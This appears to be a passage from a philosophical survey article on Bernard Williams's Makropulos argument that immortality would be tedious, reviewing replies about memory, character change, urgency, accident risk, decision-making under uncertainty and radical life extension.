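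Thaddeus Metz questions whether a bored life must be meaningless. He says Mother Teresa's life would have had meaning even if she had been bored during every moment of her work with the sick, because she helped so many people. Pereira and Timmerman wonder whether voluntary boredom is the kind Williams had in mind. It probably is not, since someone who accepts boredom to help the sick still wants something very much.

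### Forgetting

Repetition bores people only if they remember what they are repeating. Belshaw says his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time would depend on remembering the other nineteen in some detail. He proposes what he calls a moving envelope, in which an immortal would remember last year very well, ten years ago reasonably well and a hundred years ago not at all. Her ability to picture the future would fade in the same way. He does not recommend complete amnesia, because a person with no memory would live too much in the moment.

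She would still know that she had seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times, so she would have no false beliefs about her past. Belshaw thinks this requires only some adjustments to human nature, since ordinary memory is already limited. Her memory would be quite unlike the one Čapek gave EM, who knew which cupboard held a will that had been there for almost a century.

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already taken the idea to its extreme in a 2014 blog post, *Goldfish pool immortality*. It includes a story about goldfish with a thirty-second memory. They greet fish they have known for a hundred years as strangers, so even the pleasure of a first meeting can be repeated. Belshaw's immortal could likewise climb Mount Whitney again after a century and be just as proud, provided that her fear of heights had also come back.

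Roy Perrett had objected to this sort of life in 1986. According to Pereira and Timmerman, he called it "nauseating" and thought it would be meaningless even if it was never boring, because the immortal keeps forgetting her progress towards her goals. He argued that either she can never reach a given goal or she has already reached it infinitely many times. But neither has to be true of someone who was born, because her past will always be finite, however long she lives, and she may still have achievable goals ahead of her.

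It is harder to dismiss the thought that she enjoys a novel only because she has forgotten reading it two hundred times before. Belshaw admits that people may lack firm intuitions about such a case, though he does not think her life obviously lacks meaning. Much would depend on what she forgot. Forgetting a novel's plot is no great misfortune, but someone who remembered nothing of a long marriage would have lost part of what made her life worth prolonging.

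### Slow changes of character

The other half of Williams's dilemma is about an immortal who avoids boredom by changing. The patient in McMahan's case of the cure changes character all at once, but an immortal could change over centuries. Fischer points out that people expect to change gradually in an ordinary life and do not think death would be better than changing. Someone who thrives on the excitement of Manhattan can foresee wanting a quiet flat somewhere warm when she is old.

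Fischer thinks it matters how a person's character changes. She could value a future in which she revises her character by reflecting on her experience, but she would have reason to dread one in which somebody brainwashed or deceived her. He grants that a committed conservative Republican may find it unthinkable that he will ever become a liberal Democrat, but doubts that the man would rather die than change.

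Sophie-Grace Chappell argued in 2009 that an immortal's projects need not all end at once, because "they overlap like the threads in a rope". If an immortal starts a new project every twenty years and each lasts forty, she will always have two in progress, and when one ends the other will give her a reason to go on. But she will share no project with the person she was fifty years earlier. Chappell thinks that a woman of thirty still has reason to care about herself at a thousand, because the later life and its projects will be hers.

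Marya Schechtman had already argued in 2001 that gradual change is not always reassuring, since a person can be "robbed of her identity slowly as well as quickly". Pereira and Timmerman illustrate this with someone who gradually becomes a political extremist, or obsessed with golf. They concede that "robbed" is a loaded word, because it suggests that someone else changes her against her will. Their example of extremism is loaded too, since becoming an extremist is bad however long it takes. A woman of thirty has much less to fear if at a thousand she will be kind and contented, and merely have interests that she cannot yet understand. Ben Bradley goes further, arguing that as long as she remains the same person, it makes no difference to what is in her interest whether her character stays the same.

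Belshaw adds that someone can want to live for ever without wanting anything in particular a thousand years from now. He imagines Max, who wants to be alive in thirty years and expects that he will then want another thirty, and so on without end. Fischer makes a similar point about weeks in The Philosophers' Magazine. He would choose an extra week every time, and he regards this as equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The two are not quite equivalent, because someone who chooses one week at a time can stop if her life goes badly. Max's reasoning seems sound for someone who can stop, as EM could.

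David Benatar further objected in *The Human Predicament* (2017) that Williams's argument would also apply to children. A small child has none of the ambitions she will have at forty and could not understand most of them. As a child, for instance, either Pereira or Timmerman wanted to play soccer professionally and had no idea what being a philosopher involved. If nobody has reason to live on into a life with completely new categorical desires, then small children have no reason to grow up, which is absurd.

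Pereira and Timmerman think it would be ad hoc for a defender of Williams to limit the rule to immortals. The defender might instead say that it is rational for a child to go on living but not irrational for her to stop. Pereira and Timmerman find it hard to believe that stopping would not be irrational for a child with a good future. The reply would also make it rational for an adult to choose immortality, which Williams wanted to deny.

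A better defence would draw on Williams's theory of reasons, which ties a person's reasons to her present motives. On this theory, a three-year-old may have no reason to want the life of a middle-aged philosopher, however good that life will be for her. But if a life can be good for someone who has no reason to want it yet, the same might be true of an endless life.

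## What the argument means for a much longer life, 2009 to 2026

Nobody can offer an endless life, but some researchers hope to slow or stop ageing. If they succeeded, people would face a choice like EM's. *Radical life extension* means lengthening healthy life far beyond the present human maximum without making it endless. Several arguments against immortality depend on life having no end, so they may not apply to someone choosing between eighty years and three hundred.

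### Would anything be urgent?

Williams worried about content-boredom. Other philosophers have given reasons to fear motivation-boredom, because an immortal could always put things off. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Martha Nussbaum suggested that people love, work and bring up children as intensely as they do partly because they know their chances are limited. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler made a similar claim about what people value.

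In *Death* (2009), Todd May used his own life as an example. He once wanted to be a novelist but became a philosopher. With endless time he could have been both, and also cycled from New York to Arizona, so he would have avoided one painful kind of regret. But he thinks friendships would become less serious, because another friend of the same sort would always turn up eventually.

Aaron Smuts put the worry more strongly in 2011. In a passage that Pereira and Timmerman quote, he says immortals "would risk nothing in delaying any given pursuit". Even immortals who wanted to be the first to discover something would have no reason to hurry, because everyone would eventually forget the discovery and someone could make it again. Pereira and Timmerman reply that a person may want to be the first, not merely to believe that she is. They add that people generally prefer good things sooner, and they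 see no reason to think immortals would lose this preference.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that medically immortal people would still die in accidents, so they could never count on having time later. They also think that even someone who could not die would have some deadlines, since the pyramids are wearing away and a child takes her first steps only once. Someone in agony would also have reason not to wait, because being able to seek relief next century would be little comfort.

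How much urgency accidents would create depends on how common they are. Stephen Cave, in his book *Immortality* (2012), reports a calculation by Steven Austad, a longevity researcher then at the University of Texas. Austad estimated that people who were free of ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average. If the risk is the same every year, it is 1 in 5,775, with these results:

| Years | Share of people still alive |
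|---|---|
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 5,775 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | about 3 in 100 million |

Half of these people would be dead after about 4,000 years, but the average lifespan would be higher because a few would live much longer. Cave warns that the estimate assumes life would stay as safe for thousands of years as it is in the United States today, which seems unlikely given how much of history has been violent or poor.

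The figures support Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin only up to a point. Someone who put off writing a novel for ten years would have about a 1 in 580 chance of dying first, and if she put it off for a thousand years, a 16% chance. She has a reason to start now, but not a strong one. Because her yearly risk of dying never rises, she can always expect another 5,775 years on average, so she will never feel, as people commonly do at sixty, that time is getting short.

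Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that people already live much longer than people did 150 years ago and have not become listless. That is some evidence, but life expectancy has only roughly doubled since then, whereas Austad's figure is about seventy times a present lifespan. The evidence is more reassuring about a life of two or three centuries that ends in ordinary ageing. EM faced that kind of end, and she went to Prague because of it.

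Smuts also complained that immortals could take no pride in what they achieved. Given infinite time, a monkey with a typewriter will produce Shakespeare's plays, so an immortal's success might show only that she had kept trying. This argument works only if the time is infinite, and three hundred years is far too short to write *Hamlet* by accident.

### Choosing without knowing

Some philosophers have given up Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable but still advise against endless life. Gorman accepts that some people might enjoy living for ever. A painter might want to paint her best picture yet, and want the same again each time she succeeded. Someone else might want to do one good deed a day, and would never run out of good deeds to do because the world keeps changing. A person without such a desire might forget an old pursuit and take it up again, provided she did not find this futile.

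Gorman doubts that anyone can know beforehand that she is like this. To find out, she would have to live far longer than anyone has. Gorman gives the choice roughly these values:

| | She would eventually be bored for ever | She would stay interested for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Take the elixir | −∞ | +∞ |
| Refuse it | 100 | 100 |

The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. But if *p* is the chance that she would stay interested, the elixir is worth *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × ∞, which is undefined for any *p* between 0 and 1. Gorman concludes that we should be very cautious about choosing immortality.

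David Beglin also argued in 2017 that we cannot make an informed choice, but for a different reason. He suspects that over an endless life a person would have so many projects that "the significance of our substantive commitments would become diluted". We do not know whether an immortal would find some new way of deciding what matters.

Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is just as risky, because it might mean missing an infinite amount of good. They think someone who wants to maximise expected value may therefore choose it. This argument fails because, as Gorman argues, there is no expected value to maximise. But they are right that the table supports refusal no better than acceptance. To justify refusing, a person also needs to dread endless misery more than she would regret missing endless happiness, as many people probably do.

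Being able to stop the treatment removes the infinite loss. Suppose a good year is worth 1 and a bored year −1, and that without treatment a woman would have a hundred good years. With it, she enjoys life until she is 200, then spends twenty bored years becoming sure that her boredom is permanent before she stops. Her total is 180, which is better than the 100 she would have had without treatment, even though she ended up bored. If she gets bored at 110 and cannot bring herself to stop for fifty years, her total is only 60.

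The option to stop is therefore valuable only to someone who would use it. EM is a discouraging example. If her soul died at 130, the later of the two ages she mentions, she had been bored for 207 years by the time of the play, which makes her total −77. She still went looking for another dose of the elixir because she feared death.

Gorman urged caution again in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022), a reply to a book by Fischer. It argues that if meaning belongs to a life as a whole, an immortal life could not be recognisably human, whereas Fischer thinks it would be. This is less of a problem for a life of three hundred years, because it has a beginning and an end like any other.

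In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) takes Williams's argument to require even less than Gorman does. He does not dispute the critics' point that we may never run out of things to live for. He thinks the argument requires only that running out is conceivable, and that anyone who does run out will have died too late.

Dying too late is a real misfortune, and people who want longer lives often say little about it. But it could also happen at seventy. If the possibility were a sufficient reason to refuse more life, it would also be a reason to refuse cancer treatment at fifty. Someone offered a longer life has to weigh the risk of dying too late against the risk of dying too early, and for most healthy people with plans, dying too early is surely the greater risk. If she can stop the life-extending treatment, she will live too long only by the time it takes her to notice and act.

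### When the world changes

A person might also keep all her interests but lose the things she was interested in. Mitchell-Yellin thinks this is the main danger in a very long life, and that philosophers have missed it because they followed Williams in talking about desires. Someone who wants a watch has no reason to go on wanting it once she has it. But if she values the watch, she goes on looking after it and minds when it gets scratched. Caring for something this way is never finished while it exists, so getting what she values does not use up her reasons to live.

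The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun has objected that people can run out of ways to engage with something that is still as valuable as ever. Mitchell-Yellin answers with examples of people who have cared about the same thing nearly all their lives, such as a lifelong Red Sox fan and a woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who holds her dying husband's hand. Such cases may, as he grants, be weak evidence about an immortal, but they are better evidence about someone who lives to 150.

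Mitchell-Yellin holds that nobody can sensibly keep valuing something that no longer exists. In his view, a widow may treasure her memories but can no longer sensibly value the relationship. Many widows would disagree, though they would probably agree that they had lost something. Over centuries a person would also lose landscapes, works of art and whole professions.

Ordinary old people suffer these losses too. EM outlived everyone because she alone had taken the elixir, whereas a treatment open to everyone would postpone some of the losses. If a husband and wife each had a 1 in 5,775 chance of dying in an accident each year, and the risks were independent, they could expect about 2,900 years before one of them was widowed.

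Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds a related danger in Williams's remark that very varied experiences would have left EM unaffected. Behrendt takes the remark to describe someone who withdraws because the world has become strange to her. On this reading, she still cares about the same things as before and withdraws to protect them, not because she is bored.

Behrendt calls this the curmudgeonly attitude to change. Her examples are small, such as a book coming out only in digital form, a friendly little town filling up with chain stores, and young people never having heard of the music someone loves. The curmudgeon can still play her records at home, but she had always relied, without noticing, on other people caring about them too. As Behrendt puts it, "I am increasingly alone in caring about the things I care about." Each change is bearable by itself, but after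 enough of them the curmudgeon can no longer make plans that mean anything to her, and hiding from the world makes this worse.

Behrendt does not think this is bound to happen, because some people like change. If many people took the treatment, a curmudgeon would also have plenty of contemporaries who remembered the same songs, and Williams's world of Bourbons might suit her well.

Being able to stop the treatment would help the curmudgeon less than someone who was bored. EM's boredom ends when she dies. Behrendt says that a mortal curmudgeon also cares how people will live after her death, and dying doesn't change that.

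### The present dispute over life extension

In *The Case Against Death* (2022), the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden argues that people should be able to live as long as they like, barring accidents and murder, and writes that "nothing is more important than preventing good people from dying". He doubts that he would want to live for ever. His proposal includes the option to die, which he would take when death seemed better than anything further life could offer.

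Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025), in *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, reply that a person with a good life could still reasonably settle for a hundred years. They imagine someone who must decide at about 25 whether to stop ageing, and who finds meaning in serving the good of others. They compare choosing a limited life to marriage. Marrying one person rather than five may be a mere convention, but people find meaning in limiting themselves in this way. They add that love is hard work, and that a person may want to know how long she must keep it up, as a runner wants to know the length of a race.

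They also consider the obvious objection that she could try the treatment and stop if she disliked it. They answer that if many people tried it, governments might have to restrict births, and society might change in ways nobody had agreed to. Linden expects people who live longer to have fewer children, and suggests some couples might have to choose between a large family and the treatment. The debate over the formula in Čapek's play was about similar problems.

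Their other answer is more personal. They imagine someone of 225 telling a partner of 190 years that death now seems better than continuing their life together. The partner might beg, "Please don't choose to die! Am I not enough for you?" The sums about stopping left out this burden. People who die of old age now don't have to explain themselves to anyone, but if death came only by accident or by choice, anyone who wanted to die would have to tell the people who loved her.

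But love can also be a reason to live longer, since other people may need her. Moeller and colleagues concede that much of their argument would equally support deciding in advance to live to 200 or 300. They give other reasons for choosing a hundred, such as competition for jobs and how tiring centuries of manual work would be. They have shown that it can be sensible to decline the treatment, which Linden denies for most people with good lives, but they have not shown, or claimed to show, that anyone should decline it.

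Fischer still disagrees with Williams. In *Why Immortality Could Be Good* (2023), he returned to his 1994 article and complained that Williams had distorted the whole debate. He now connects his distinction between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures with one that the philosopher Kieran Setiya takes from Aristotle. Some activities, such as finishing a novel, aim at a goal and may lose their appeal once one reaches it. Others, such as listening to music, have no such goal, and Fischer agrees with Setiya that some of these can stay attractive indefinitely. This explains why achieving one's ambitions need not leave one with nothing to do, but not why EM lost interest in singing. Fischer has also come to think that it is irrational to fear death if there is no afterlife. Someone who agreed with him could still want a longer life, and would perhaps find it easier than EM did to let it end.

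In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Cave and Fischer (2023) debate the question, including what longer lives would mean for society and the planet. Cave argued in an earlier book that time is valuable because it is scarce, so people with infinite time could not decide rationally how to spend it. People who merely did not age would still have finite time.

Levin (2024), in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, argues that neither supporters nor critics of an ageless existence can know whether it would be better than our present one. Levin relies on Immanuel Kant, who held that we can understand only what we could possibly experience, and takes him to imply that we cannot conceive of our own existence as endless. If so, we cannot compare an endless existence with the life we have. The criticism applies equally to the philosopher Nick Bostrom,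 who promises ageless people lasting bliss, and to Hans Jonas and Leon Kass, who think mortality is a blessing.

The argument from Kant applies at most to infinite life. Levin uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably, but admits that ageless people could still die in accidents and that we can think of an ageless life as simply a longer one. Someone can decide whether to have the health of a thirty-year-old at ninety without imagining an infinite life.

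Levin separately argues that choosing agelessness could not be prudent for an individual, because it would be what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that a person cannot properly imagine beforehand and that may change what she wants. But having a first child is one of Paul's own examples, and few people think becoming a parent is always imprudent. It is also unclear whether someone can prudently refuse what she cannot assess.

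Asking people how long they want to live does not settle much either. Moeller and colleagues, citing Linden's book, report that nearly 70% of Americans would want to die between the ages of 78 and 100. They do not say how many people answered, or whether the question assumed the usual frailty of old age, which could change the answer a lot. Comparisons of boredom at different ages are also limited, because the longest verified life so far, Jeanne Calment's, ended at 122, when by EM's reckoning she was barely old enough for her soul to die.
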